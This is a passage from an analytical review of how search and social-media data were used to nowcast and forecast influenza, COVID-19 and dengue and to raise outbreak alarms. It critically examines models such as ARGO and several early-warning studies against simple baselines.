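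The penalty depends on the size of each term's weight, not on what the term means. In the one-week example, it would be lower for the basketball term, which has a weight of 0.1 rather than 0.2. The penalty screens out chance matches only over many weeks, when a term that tracks flu by accident no longer improves the fit enough to offset its penalty. In practice, ARGO kept an average of 14 of the 100 terms each week, and it often gave the holiday and basketball terms a weight of zero.

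The equation could have up to four separate penalties, which the team wanted to choose by testing the model on weeks left out of the fit. With only 104 weeks, the results were too noisy to determine four values, so the team used a single penalty, λ.

### What weekly refitting repaired

Every week ARGO drops the oldest week from its window, adds the newest and re-estimates all its weights. Suppose Google changes its search page in a way that doubles the number of flu searches per sick person. Google Flu Trends, which was retrained on CDC data once a year, would have overestimated flu for the rest of the winter. ARGO would begin adjusting its weights when the next official figure arrived, and its use of last week's flu level would limit the error until then.

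Yang and colleagues tested the model on the weeks from March 2009 to July 2015. The table gives each method's root mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large errors, as a multiple of the persistence baseline's error. Values below 1 mean the method was more accurate than the baseline, which repeats last week's figure.

| Method | Whole period | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season | 2014–15 season |
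|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 | 0.70 |
| Autoregressive, three past weeks | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 | 0.93 |
| The same plus Flu Trends | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

ARGO's error was about a third smaller than that of the autoregressive model with Flu Trends added. The paper describes ARGO as twice as accurate, but that figure compares squared errors, which makes the difference look larger. The only method more accurate than ARGO during the 2009 pandemic had an advantage, since the Flu Trends figures came from a later version of the system that may have been trained on data from that outbreak.

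Refitting only partly solved the Flu Trends problem, because it corrects a mistake only after the official figure reveals it. In the week ending 2 May 2009, when the new H1N1 virus was spreading, ARGO's estimate was too low because it relied on data from earlier seasons. By the following week, refitting had shifted weight from past flu figures to searches. In the winter of 2012–13, ARGO still missed the peak by a week, compared with about four weeks for Flu Trends. A long training window also slows the adjustment. A year after a change to the search page, half the training weeks would still date from before it.

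The gain shown in the table may not have come entirely from searches, because the plain autoregressive model used three past weeks of data, while ARGO used 52 and so could also account for the season. *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data* (2019) made a fairer comparison by giving the autoregressive model 52 weeks too, and ARGO still did better. But that version of ARGO also used electronic health records, so its advantage can't be credited to searches alone.

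The model still performed well when given the CDC's figures as first published instead of the revised ones. It was also fairly robust to the instability of Google Trends data. Across 25 different downloads of the same terms in April 2015, its estimates were three times as stable as those of an earlier method that was refitted weekly but had no autoregressive part.

### Two-day forecasts for Chinese provinces

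A model that needs two years of weekly data could not be used for COVID-19 in February 2020. Liu, Clemente and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning methodology for real-time forecasting*, adapted ARGO to 32 Chinese provinces during the first wave. From 3 to 21 February, they forecast the number of newly confirmed cases over the next two days. The case data began on 10 January, so the first forecasts were based on about a dozen two-day totals per province.

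The lasso regression used past cases, deaths, Baidu searches and the number of news articles. Baidu limited researchers' access, so the model included only three search terms, which translate as "COVID-19 symptoms", "how many degrees" and "symptoms of fever". The news counts came from 311 Chinese media sites. Lampos and colleagues tried to subtract the influence of news from their search score, whereas this team used the regression to estimate how much weight to give news.

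To make up for limited data, the team grouped provinces whose epidemics had risen and fallen together and trained one model per group. It then made 100 copies of each data point and added a little random noise to each copy. Finally, it added forecasts from GLEAM, a mechanistic simulation that divides the world into more than 3,000 populations centred on airports and simulates infected travellers moving between them.

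The team added these ingredients one at a time and counted the provinces in which each version had a smaller error than persistence:

| Version | Provinces better than persistence (of 32) |
|---|---|
| Past cases in the province only | 5 |
| With Baidu searches and news | 7 |
| With similar provinces grouped | 17 |
| With noisy copies of the data | 25 |
| With the GLEAM simulation | 27 |

Adding searches and news together made the model beat the baseline in two more provinces, and grouping and copying the scarce data did so in another 18. The team never tried grouping and copying without searches, so it is unclear from the table whether searches were still needed once those methods were added. The regression still gave searches weight in many provinces, while the weight on news often shrank during February.

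This is nonetheless an unusually realistic test, because Liu and colleagues made the forecasts live, using figures that China's health authorities had not yet revised. The test is small, however, with no more than ten forecasts per province, all from the same three weeks of one wave.

### Forecasting deaths in eight countries

Lampos and colleagues ran a similar test on deaths. Their autoregressive model used deaths over the past six days to forecast daily deaths 7 and 14 days ahead. A second model added search data. Both were Gaussian processes, which predict from the outcomes of similar past situations and do not assume a straight-line relationship. The team retrained both models every day and tested them in eight countries from 20 April to 24 May 2020.

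Adding searches cut the autoregressive model's average error by 33% at 7 days and by 34% at 14 days. These are the figures that make searches look most useful, and they depend on a weak opponent. On a scale that makes the countries comparable, the average errors were:

| Model | 7 days ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Past deaths only | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Past deaths and searches | 0.198 | 0.253 |
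| Persistence | 0.187 | 0.266 |

At 7 days, the model based on past deaths alone was more than 50% worse than persistence, a forecast that simply repeats today's number. Adding search data made it roughly as accurate as persistence. The model with search data beat persistence in three countries at 7 days (the United Kingdom, Australia and Greece) and in five at 14 days. In Canada it was clearly worse than persistence at both horizons, and its average error at 7 days was 55 deaths a day, compared with 34 for persistence.

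The slight 5% advantage at 14 days makes sense, since today's death count is less useful for predicting deaths two weeks away, while today's searches may come from people who have just fallen ill. But it was measured over five weeks in which deaths were falling in most of these countries, and errors varied so much from day to day that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Four weeks ahead in the United States

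A longer test came from Ma and Yang (2021), in *COVID-19 Forecasts Using Internet Search Information in the United States*. They forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead, from July 2020 to October 2021, with a descendant of ARGO. For a forecast made on day T of deaths l days later, the equation is

D(T+l) = μ + Σ αᵢ · D(T−i) + Σ βⱼ · C(T+l−j) + Σ δₖ · Sₖ(T+l−Oₖ) + weekday terms

D is daily deaths over the past week, C is confirmed cases 7, 14, 21 and 28 days before the target date, and Sₖ is the search volume for term k. The weekday terms account for health departments reporting fewer deaths on some days of the week than on others.

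Searches for term k usually precede deaths by Oₖ days. If Oₖ is 21, a forecast for 14 days from now uses searches from a week ago. A forecast for 28 days from now would need searches from next week, so the model uses today's instead.

Ma and Yang began with 256 search terms and measured each one's correlation with deaths between April and June 2020, at every lag from 4 to 35 days. They kept the 23 terms whose correlation exceeded 0.5 at the best lag. They left out the weeks before April because many early searches came from curiosity and fear. They chose the terms and lags before the test period began, so later events could not have influenced the choice.

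The model still had 41 weights to learn from a moving window of 56 days, and the lasso penalty again kept them in check. The short window lets the model adapt quickly, at the cost of more noise. The average errors for the whole country, in deaths per week, were:

| Model | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 1,375 | 2,110 | 2,888 | 3,616 |
| Past deaths and cases | 1,194 | 1,813 | 2,607 | 3,559 |
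| Searches only | 1,341 | 2,002 | 2,280 | 3,118 |
| All three | 1,188 | 1,584 | 2,106 | 2,908 |

Adding search data reduced the error in forecasts of deaths by only 0.5% one week ahead, but by 13% two weeks ahead and 19% three weeks ahead. Three and four weeks ahead, a model using only search data was more accurate than one using past deaths and cases. Most people who will die next week already appear in the case counts, whereas many of those who will die in three weeks have only just fallen ill. These results are the clearest support for using search data in any COVID-19 version of ARGO, because they come from a comparison with a sensible model over 15 months.

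Deaths were harder to forecast at the state level, where many terms had too few searches to register. Ma and Yang therefore blended each state's search figures with those of its region, giving the state two-thirds of the weight. Even so, the state version of the model did worse than persistence one week ahead, with an average error of 50 deaths compared with 46 for persistence.

Ma and Yang then borrowed information across states with ARGOX, which Yang, Ning and Kou (2021) had developed for flu in *Use Internet search data to accurately track state level influenza epidemics*. Each week, they used whichever of three versions had been most accurate for each state over the previous 15 weeks. This combination beat persistence by 8% one week ahead and by 21% four weeks ahead. They did not run a state-level version without searches, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from neighbouring states.

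The model's average error for the country over the four weeks was 1,944 deaths, the fourth-lowest among the seven forecasts that Ma and Yang compared. A model from the University of Massachusetts had the lowest error, 1,270 deaths, and the combined forecast that the CDC published had an error of 1,338.

### Which keywords help

Ma and Yang chose their keywords using three months of data. Shishkin, Kuzmin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the accuracy of COVID-19 incidence and mortality predictions using Google Trends*, studied keyword choice using monthly data from 2020 to 2022 for the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. They ranked terms by how closely searches for each one tracked reported cases in the same month, then added the four best and four worst terms to three kinds of model, one at a time and in combinations.

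The models were ARIMA, which extends the autoregressive model by also using its own past errors; Prophet, which adds up a trend and a seasonal pattern; and XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Decision trees cannot predict a value higher than any in their training data, which is a serious problem when an epidemic is growing, so the team trained XGBoost on month-to-month changes. The team trained each model on the first 12 months and used it to predict the next two, then repeated this with 13 months of training data, and so on up to 34.

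Adding search terms improved the models' accuracy mainly when the terms were high-ranked. The best term, "covid test", reduced the ARIMA model's typical error by 58% with 12 months of training data and by 78% with 13, but by only 11% with 14. The team reported error reductions of 50% to 90% in most scenarios, though those for XGBoost were usually below 50%. The worst terms, including "stay home" and "shortness of breath", did not consistently improve ARIMA or Prophet and sometimes made them much less accurate. Even weak terms slightly improved XGBoost. Adding more good terms to a good one made little difference.

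Three features of the design make the gains look larger than a health department could expect:

- The models need the search data for the months they predict. They can therefore fill a gap while official figures are late, but they can't forecast a month whose searches have not happened yet.
- Shishkin and colleagues ranked the terms with hindsight. "Covid omicron" was among the top four and went into models trained only on 2020, a year before the variant had a name.
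- The gains are relative to the same model without searches. Twelve monthly figures are very little for an ARIMA model to learn from, and the study includes no persistence baseline.

Search volume for "covid omicron" was flat until late 2021 and then rose sharply with cases, so the term ranked high by correlation. But it made the models less accurate, and at one training length it more than tripled the ARIMA error. Shishkin and colleagues concluded that researchers should not choose keywords by correlation alone.

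Searches for "covid test" may predict reported cases very well but track incidence less well. People look for a test when they feel ill, but also when an employer or airline requires one, and more testing finds more cases.

For deaths, the best terms were "funeral", "obituary" and "mortuary", and the gains were much smaller. Shishkin and colleagues suggest that American families rarely need to search for a funeral home because hospitals and coroners refer them to one. They also note that searches for "coffin" can jump at Halloween.

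Other teams used neural networks instead of a weighted sum. Ma and Yang list two early examples, one for Iran and one covering the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Both used long short-term memory networks, which read a series in order and retain information about earlier values. These networks can represent patterns that a weighted sum can't, such as search volume affecting the estimate only above some level. They also have far more weights to learn, which makes them poorly suited to an epidemic with only a few months of data.

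### Treating recent counts as incomplete

All the models described so far treat the latest official figures as complete, which causes large errors where reporting is slow. In Rio de Janeiro, only about 25% of dengue cases reach the official database within a week, and fewer than half within two weeks. If the city has a steady 400 cases a week, the database shows about 100 for last week, and an autoregressive model would wrongly estimate that cases had fallen sharply.

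A nowcast in the strict sense has to estimate the cases that have not yet been reported. Mizzi, Preis and colleagues (2021), in *Faster indicators of dengue fever case counts using Google and Twitter*, built such a model for Rio using data from 2012 to 2016. Their model is similar to the method that New York's health department used for COVID-19, which learns the usual pattern of reporting delays. Unlike that method, their model can also use online data.

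The model predicts n(t,d), the number of patients who saw a doctor in week t and whose records arrived d weeks later. The expected value λ(t,d) follows

log λ(t,d) = μ + α(t) + β(d) + γ · log G(t) + δ · log T(t)

α(t) is the level of dengue in week t, which drifts gradually from week to week in the model. β(d) is the delay pattern, which is also smooth. G(t) is the volume of Google searches about dengue in the state, and T(t) is the number of tweets from the city that mention a personal experience of dengue. The total for a week is the number of reports that have arrived plus the model's estimates of those that have not.

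Suppose Rio had 200 cases last week, searches have doubled since then, and the fitted value of γ is 0.5. The model's initial estimate for this week would be 200 without search data and 200 × 2^0.5, or about 283, with it. Reports that have already arrived then raise or lower the estimate. After two months, nearly all the reports for that week are in, and the searches barely affect the estimate. Searches therefore have the most influence when few reports have arrived, whereas an ordinary autoregressive model with search data uses the same weights however complete the reports are.

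Mizzi and colleagues found that online data made the estimates more accurate and narrowed their uncertainty ranges. Google and Twitter data together worked slightly better than either alone. They refitted the model every week on the reports that would have been available at the time, and designed it for InfoDengue, a system that monitors outbreaks in hundreds of Brazilian cities.

Dengue was an easier test than COVID-19 because it returns every year and Brazilians know its name. In 2015, however, Zika arrived and received heavy news coverage. Mizzi and colleagues also tried adding searches for Zika and chikungunya, which cause symptoms similar to dengue's and are carried by the same mosquito. From 2015 on, these searches were about as closely related to dengue cases as dengue searches had been over the whole period.

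### Working back from reports to infections

The Rio model estimates how many cases will eventually be recorded for a given week. In *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021) wanted to know when people had fallen ill, which American data did not show. The daily figures most researchers used counted cases on the day a health department published them, typically five to ten days after the first symptoms.

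If p(k) is the share of cases that are published k days after symptoms begin, and x(t) is the number of people who fall ill on day t and later appear in the counts, the expected number of reports on day t is

y(t) = p(1) · x(t−1) + p(2) · x(t−2) + p(3) · x(t−3) + …

Deconvolution estimates how many people fell ill each day from the number of cases reported each day. Suppose half of all cases are reported one day after symptoms begin and half after two, and that 100, 200, 300 and 400 people fall ill on four successive days. The reports on days 2 to 5 are then 50, 150, 250 and 350. The 50 reports on day 2 are half of the people who fell ill on day 1, so 50 / 0.5 = 100 people fell ill that day. The other 50 are reported on day 3. Subtracting them from that day's 150 reports leaves 100, which is half of the people who fell ill on day 2, so that number is 200. The same calculation gives the later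 days.

Errors in the reports don't fade over time. If the first report is 60 instead of 50, the same arithmetic gives 120, 180, 320 and 380, so a mistake of ten cases makes every later estimate wrong by 20, alternately too high and too low. Jahja and colleagues therefore added a penalty that discourages jagged curves. Estimates for the most recent days are even less reliable, because few or none of the people who have just fallen ill have been counted yet.

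Estimating p(k) was also difficult. The CDC published anonymous records with dates of first symptoms, but only once a month. In September 2021 they covered about 30 million of the roughly 40 million reported cases, and nearly all of Texas was missing. Recent records also included only cases with short delays, so the team had to correct for the cases that had not arrived yet.

### Blending six estimates

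For the latest ten days, Jahja and colleagues used five other signals from Delphi's collection. Two were counts of doctor visits, one for confirmed COVID-19 and one for COVID-like illness, from insurance claims processed by Change Healthcare. The third was a count of visits for COVID-like illness in claims from other health systems. The fourth was responses to the Facebook survey's question about sick people in the community, and the fifth was Google searches for loss of smell or taste.

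For each of the five signals, the team trained a model on past data to convert the signal's current value into an estimated number of infections. An autoregressive model of past infection estimates produced a sixth estimate. The last step, called sensor fusion, combined the six estimates into one, and the team compared several ways of doing this.

Blending estimates improves accuracy because their errors partly cancel. If six estimates each had a typical error of 30 and their errors were unrelated, the average would have a typical error of 30 / √6, or about 12. The gain must be smaller here because three of the five outside signals come from medical claims, and all three fall together when doctors' offices close for Thanksgiving. The survey and the searches do not depend on doctor visits, so they improve a blend more than their own accuracy would suggest.

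The team produced estimates for every day from October 2020 to the start of June 2021, for the 50 states and the 200 most populous counties. It used vintage data throughout, meaning each figure as it stood on the day of the estimate. In an example from early February 2021, deconvolution alone was far from the later, settled curve for the most recent days, while the blended estimates stayed close to it. Adding the outside signals also made it possible to estimate the previous day, which deconvolution alone cannot do because case counts arrive a day late and a case takes at least another day to be reported.

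The settled curve is a deconvolution of the case counts as they stood on 30 August 2021. The test therefore measures how well the blend predicts the same method's later estimates. Both the blend and the settled curve omit infections that never reached a laboratory. Jahja and colleagues explicitly defined their target as symptomatic infections that eventually appear in case reports. They judged that including untested infections would require assumptions that nobody could check.

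Running the system today would require replacing two of its five outside signals, because the Facebook survey and Delphi's feed of Google symptom searches have ended.

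## Detecting the start of a new wave

The models described so far estimate a number, such as this week's infections or next month's deaths. A health department often needs something simpler, a yes-or-no alarm for the start of a new wave, so that it can order tests or free hospital beds before the rise is obvious.

A model that estimates case levels well may still be poor at detecting a new wave. Suppose a county reports 100 cases a week all summer, then 150, 225 and 340. The persistence baseline is exactly right all summer, so its average error is small, but it rises only after cases have risen. A search index that is always half the right level could still make a good alarm, because halving every value leaves the growth rate unchanged. For the same reason, the rescaling in Google Trends does little harm to an alarm based only on growth.

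A detection rule can raise a false alarm or miss an outbreak. Sensitivity is the share of outbreaks that were preceded by an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that were followed by an outbreak. A rule that raises an alarm every day misses no outbreaks, but its precision is too low for it to be useful. Raising the alarm threshold usually improves precision but lowers sensitivity.

### Fitting a curve to every fortnight

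Kogan, Clemente and colleagues (2021), in *An early warning approach to monitor COVID-19 activity with multiple digital traces*, built an alarm for the US states from several signals. These included tweets containing any of 16 words, Google searches for terms such as "fever" and "covid", and doctors' searches in UpToDate, a medical reference database. They also used fever readings from Kinsa's internet-connected thermometers and the GLEAM simulation, which Liu's team had used for China. They compared these signals with confirmed cases, deaths, and doctor visits for influenza-like illness above the level of a normal flu season.

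For each signal, the team fitted an exponential curve to the latest 14 days:

y(t) = β · exp(γ(t − t₀)) + ε(t)

Here t₀ is the first day of the window, β is the level on that day, γ is the daily growth rate and ε is noise. A γ of 0.05 means the signal doubles in about 14 days.

Many pairs of β and γ fit a two-week window of noisy data almost equally well, so the team drew 5,000 pairs, favoring those that fit better, and kept about 900. The probability p that the signal is not growing is the share of these pairs with a γ of zero or less. When p fell below 0.05, the team recorded an "uptrend". It then moved the window forward by a day and repeated the calculation.

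This rule measures how certain the growth is, not how fast it is, so a smooth rise of 1% a day can trigger it, while a doubling amid large swings may not.

To combine n signals, the team took the harmonic mean of their probabilities:

p = n / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₙ)

Small p-values dominate the harmonic mean. If one of five signals has a p-value of 0.001 and the other four have 0.5, the harmonic mean is 0.005, which is below the 0.05 threshold, so one signal alone triggers the alarm. The team prevented this by treating any p-value below 0.02 as 0.02, which raises the mean in this example to 0.086. A second signal with a p-value of 0.02 lowers the mean to 0.047 and triggers the alarm.

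Fisher's method is more sensitive than the harmonic mean, but it assumes the signals are independent. Three signals with p-values of 0.1 would give a combined p-value of about 0.03 under Fisher's method and 0.1 under the harmonic mean. Tweets and searches are not independent, since one alarming headline can raise both. Kogan and colleagues used the harmonic mean, accepting lower sensitivity to get fewer false alarms.

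### Nineteen days' warning in spring 2020

In the first wave, from March to May 2020, Twitter was the first signal to rise in 35 states and Google in 7. UpToDate was the last in 37 states but still rose before confirmed cases. The combined signal led cases by a median of 19.5 days and deaths by 29 days.

Slow testing probably explains part of the 19.5 days, and it may also explain part of the leads that Lampos's team measured. The combined signal rose at the same time as the excess doctor visits, even though the team treated those figures as ten days late. If that timing is right, an existing surveillance system would have given the warning just as early. But the comparison is uncertain because, according to the same article, the combined signal led all three reference series by two to three weeks.

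News may also explain some of the lead. The 16 Twitter words included "panic buying" and "state of emergency", which do not indicate whether the writer is ill. In the first version of the study (Kogan, Clemente and colleagues, July 2020), tweets in New York began to grow exponentially around 2 March. The published article gives the same date for California. New York soon had one of the worst epidemics in the country, while California's cases rose gradually, so the shared date suggests that people in both states were reacting to national news.

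The best evidence that illness contributed to the rise in searches comes from Kinsa's thermometer data. In the median state, searches for "fever" began to grow within three days of fevers themselves. But Kinsa did not disclose how many users it had or exactly how it estimated fever incidence, so the researchers could not check its data for bias.

A single wave is not enough to test an alarm, however closely the alarm matches it. Every US state had an outbreak in spring 2020, so almost any alarm raised in early March would have been followed by one. A rule that used no data and raised the alarm in every state on 2 March would also have given most of them an early warning. The 50 states do not provide 50 independent tests of an alarm, because they shared the same virus, shortage of diagnostic tests and national headlines. Testing an alarm properly requires several outbreaks that it could miss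 and quiet periods in which it could go off wrongly.

During peer review, the team added data from June to September 2020. From February to September, the combined signal preceded about 75% of the uptrends in each reference series by 30 days or less. Among the individual signals, only UpToDate exceeded 60%. Precision was high, so the main weakness was missed uptrends. Lead times were less stable. GLEAM, for example, led cases by a median of 15 days in the first period and by one day in the second.

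The team also trained a model on the first period to predict when later uptrends in cases would begin. It predicted 50% of them two weeks ahead and 75% one week ahead, but the standard for a correct prediction was low. The model gave each possible date a probability, and a prediction counted as correct if the true date's probability was higher than it would be if all dates were equally likely. A forecast that spread its probability evenly over half the possible dates would therefore be correct whenever the uptrend began in that half.

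### Two years of alarms in 97 counties

Several of the same researchers ran a longer test in *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* (Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues, 2023). It covered 97 US counties from January 2020 to January 2022. Johnson & Johnson had identified some of these counties as suitable for vaccine trials, and the rest were the most populous in the country.

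The team defined an outbreak by the effective reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak began when, for two weeks in a row, reported cases implied at least a 95% probability that R was above 1. This gave 464 outbreaks. The first in each county served only as training data, which left 367 for the test. An alarm counted as early if it came in the six weeks before the outbreak. It counted as false if neither an outbreak nor any rise in cases followed within six weeks.

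The combined method is close to a vote. For each county, the team chose the six signals that had best anticipated earlier outbreaks there. A signal casts a vote when it has begun to grow, and the vote lasts three weeks. A formula turns the number of votes into a score between 0 and 1:

M = 2 / (1 + e⁻ⁿ) − 1

One vote gives 0.46, two give 0.76 and three give 0.91. With a threshold of 0.8, an alarm for the county requires three votes. The team set each threshold from the county's past outbreaks and updated it after each new outbreak.

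For comparison, the team tested single search terms and a naive rule that raised the alarm whenever a county's cases were higher than the week before. The last column below shows early warnings as a share of all early warnings and false alarms, which roughly measures how often an alarm was useful.

| Alarm | Early warnings (of 367) | Outbreaks with no alarm | False alarms | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
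| Naive rule | 337 | 6 | 617 | 35% |
| "How long does covid last?" | 237 | 75 | 374 | 39% |
| "Side effects of vaccine" | 227 | 106 | 479 | 32% |
| Combined method | 254 | 57 | 110 | 70% |

The article lists only 10 missed outbreaks for the combined method. In another 47, the score reached at least 70% of the threshold without triggering an alarm. Stolerman and colleagues call these "soft warnings" and compare them to a yellow light. Such warnings might be useful to an official who watches the score every week. The table counts these 47 as outbreaks without an alarm because someone relying on the alarm would have received no warning.

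The results for whole states were similar. The combined method gave early warning of 119 of 202 outbreaks, with 24 false alarms, while the naive rule gave early warning of 178, with 271 false alarms.

### Which alarm a health department would want

Switching from the naive rule to the combined method in the 97 counties would have lost 83 early warnings and avoided 507 false alarms, or about six for each warning lost. The naive rule is therefore the better choice only if a lost warning does more harm than about six false alarms.

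Whether the extra early warnings justify the false alarms depends on how counties respond. If a county orders more test kits or checks its staff rota, a false alarm wastes an afternoon and some money, and 337 early warnings are worth having. But six needless school closures for each extra warning would be indefensible. People also learn to ignore alarms after repeated false ones. On average, the naive rule produced more than six false alarms per county over the study, and the combined method about one.

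The choice also depends on how useful the early warnings were. The combined method most often gave its warning a full six weeks ahead. Stolerman and colleagues suggest that people may search because a relative or housemate is ill and then catch the virus later, so searches could precede confirmed infections by four to six weeks. But six weeks is long enough for many rounds of infection, and an alarm that early may have little to do with the outbreak that follows. A wide window also makes it more likely that an alarm will match an outbreak by chance.

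With 464 outbreaks in 97 counties over 104 weeks, about 28% of all weeks fell in the six weeks before an outbreak, so an alarm raised at random would look early at least 28% of the time. For a fair comparison, the useful share should be taken out of all alarms, including those followed by only a small rise in cases, which the team kept separate from false alarms. This lowers the useful share to 28% for the naive rule, 26% for "side effects of vaccine" and 64% for the combined method. These figures are rough because several alarms before one outbreak count as a single early warning, but only the combined method is clearly better than chance.

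### Why a vaccine search looked like an early warning

"Side effects of vaccine" was among the best single search terms, giving early warning of 62% of outbreaks. This is odd, because people search for it when they have been vaccinated or are thinking about it, and neither means that they are infected.

One reason is that the term set off so many alarms, about nine per county, that some were bound to precede an outbreak. Another is timing. The term anticipated 43 of the 62 outbreaks that began after 1 December 2021, when Omicron was spreading, compared with 35 for "How long does covid last?" Many Americans were probably reading about booster doses that autumn, just before a wave that reached almost every county. If so, the searches rose before the outbreaks for reasons unrelated to infections, and an alarm based on them would also go off during a future vaccination campaign, even without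 an outbreak.

Omicron also made the combined method look better than it was. The method gave early warning of 66% of outbreaks before December 2021 and 87% afterwards. The team attributes the improvement to experience with more outbreaks, which is plausible because the method relearned its settings after each one. But in December 2021, as in March 2020, a new threat was in the headlines and a wave was on its way to nearly every county, so almost any alarm would have been right.

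### Searches against a weak opponent

The combined method could select confirmed cases as well as digital signals, and did so in 52 of the 97 counties before their second outbreak and in 33 of 64 before their fifth. The searches it selected most often were "covid", "covid-19" and "covid symptoms". Twitter activity, which had moved first in 35 states in the spring of 2020, appears only once in the lists of the ten most frequently selected signals, for 3 of 15 states before their sixth outbreak.

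The study therefore doesn't show how much the searches added. A fair comparison would be with an alarm that used only case counts but learned its threshold from past outbreaks in the same way. Much of the drop from 617 false alarms to 110 could come from requiring several signs of growth instead of one small rise, whatever the signs were. Stolerman and colleagues acknowledge that two consecutive weeks of rising cases or the CDC's own community levels might make a better baseline. They chose the rule that would go off earliest, even if it gave more false alarms.

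Searches had one advantage, which was speed. To imitate what was available at the time, the team treated Google data as two days old and case data as seven days old. Even with the seven-day delay, the naive rule gave early warning of 92% of outbreaks. The definition of an outbreak required two weeks of near-certain growth in reported cases, so a rise in cases usually came first.

The method also changed between versions. In the preprint that Stolerman, Clemente and colleagues (2022) posted ten months before publication, the combined method gave 213 early warnings and 114 false alarms, while the naive rule's results were the same as in the final article. The preprint's method sometimes chose searches for acne and abdominal obesity, whereas the published one chose only from symptoms related to COVID-19. The change was sensible, but the team made it after seeing how the first version performed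 on the same 367 outbreaks. The published figure of 254 may therefore be somewhat better than the method would achieve on new outbreaks.

Some of the method's data sources are no longer available. UpToDate stopped supplying data in March 2021, during the study, and Apple had stopped updating its figures on requests for directions by April 2022. The team tested the method in only 97 of about 3,000 counties, few of them rural. Google publishes little or no data for the smallest counties, so an alarm there would have to rely on statewide data.

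### How one German study scored both 0.59 and 0.98

Wang, Lentzen and colleagues (2023), in *Development of an early alert model for pandemic situations in Germany*, used a method similar to Kogan's on German Google searches and tweets about symptoms. They reported their results as F1 scores, calculated here from precision and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

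The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if sensitivity and precision are both high. An alarm that sounds every day may have a sensitivity of 1, but if its precision is 0.1, its F1 score is only 0.18.

The team first tested direct alarms, in which a growing signal was itself the warning, on data from February 2020 to February 2022. For confirmed cases, Google and Twitter together had a precision of 0.71 and a sensitivity of 0.50, which gives an F1 of 0.59. F1 was 0.38 for hospital admissions and 0.27 for deaths. The results for cases appear to be based on only seven alarms and ten rises over the two years, with five of the alarms followed by a rise within 30 days.

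Even some of those five may have been caused more by news than by illness. The first alarm came on 2 February 2020, two weeks before the carnival in Heinsberg that led to Germany's first large documented outbreak. Few people there can have been infected by then, but many were reading about the outbreak in Wuhan.

Some single symptoms did better than the combination, such as "stuffy nose", which had an F1 of 0.75 for cases. But the team tried 168 symptoms on Google and 204 on Twitter, and with only about ten rises to match, a few would score well by luck.

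The team then trained a long short-term memory neural network on the growth rates of the searches and tweets to predict whether cases would be rising, falling or showing no clear trend. It scored 0.98 for rising cases, the most prominent figure in the article's abstract.

The test behind this score was very short. The network made one prediction for each 28-day window of data, and the 36 test windows ended on consecutive days from 27 April to 1 June 2022. Each window shares 27 of its 28 days with the next. The outcomes overlap almost as much, because each is the trend over a fortnight that starts one day after the previous one. The 36 predictions are therefore far from independent.

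The published scores imply that cases were rising in 24 of the 36 windows, falling in 6 and showing no clear trend in the other 6. Predicting "rising" every time would therefore give a sensitivity of 1, a precision of 24/36 and an F1 of 0.80. A simpler model, a random forest that used only Google data, scored 0.83.

The network did beat this guess, with about 34 of 36 predictions right, so it had learned something. But its score mostly reflects days in the middle of a rise, while the direct alarms were scored on the start of each rise. A network that recognised the 24-day rise a week late and made no other mistakes would still be right on 17 of the 24 days and have an F1 of 0.83. The gap between 0.59 and 0.98 therefore doesn't show how much better the network would be at catching a new wave.

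The 14-day forecast horizon is also shorter than it sounds, because the team dated each growth rate by the first day of the two weeks it was calculated from. An input dated 27 April used searches up to 10 May, and the matching prediction was for the trend from 11 to 24 May. The network therefore predicted the direction of cases over the two weeks starting the day after its latest search data.

Wang and colleagues' 0.98 comes from five weeks in one country, which may have included only one new rise. The 0.75 that Kogan's team reported for the United States comes from eight months of data across the states, including periods when the signals missed uptrends. The gap between the two figures is therefore weak evidence of what modern machine learning can do, though Wang and colleagues read it that way. The direct test in Germany, where such signals missed about half of the ten rises, is a better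 guide to how they handle a new wave there.

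## Who searches and posts, and why

News can set off an alarm before illness does, as it probably did in Germany in February 2020, because a day's symptom searches come from two groups of people:

searches = s · I + w · H

Here I is the number of people who are ill, and s is the share of them who search. H is the number of people who are well, and w is the share of them who search out of worry or curiosity.

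Suppose 1,000 people are ill in a city of a million, and 40% of them look up fever, along with one in every 1,000 healthy people. The ill make 400 searches and the healthy make 999, for a total of 1,399. If the number of ill people doubles, total searches rise by 29%. If a frightening headline instead doubles the share of healthy people who search, total searches rise by 71%. Searches can therefore track illness only while the shares of ill and healthy people who search hold steady, or change slowly enough for a model to relearn them. During the pandemic both shares changed, sometimes within a day.

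### The week the news reported loss of smell

Loss of smell is a good test of the media effect because few people linked it to the virus before 16 March 2020. On that day the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* published an interview in which the virologist Hendrik Streeck named loss of smell and taste as symptoms, and media around the world repeated the claim.

*Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data* (Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues, 2020) compared searches in 17 countries. Searches for anosmia began to rise in the same week in ten countries and a week later in five more, although these countries were at very different stages of the epidemic. Spain had reported 170 cases per million inhabitants by 15 March and Brazil about one, yet searches began to rise in the same week in both. Searches for "coronavirus" first rose between 19 and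 25 January in all 17 countries.

Italy was an exception. Its searches for anosmia rose from the first week of March, before newspapers had mentioned the symptom, so illness probably drove them. From each country's first case until 15 March, smell and taste searches correlated with daily new cases at 0.80 in Italy, 0.57 in Spain and 0.55 in France, but close to zero in Germany, the United States and Brazil. Sousa-Pinto and colleagues concluded that searches mostly reflect symptoms when many people are ill and the media have not yet covered the subject.

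The United Kingdom seems to contradict this, with a correlation of 0.74 but only 21 reported cases per million, compared with 58 in Germany. But its case count was probably too low, because it had more than twice as many deaths per million as Germany. The correlations are also weak evidence, because any two series that rise over the same few weeks will correlate fairly well.

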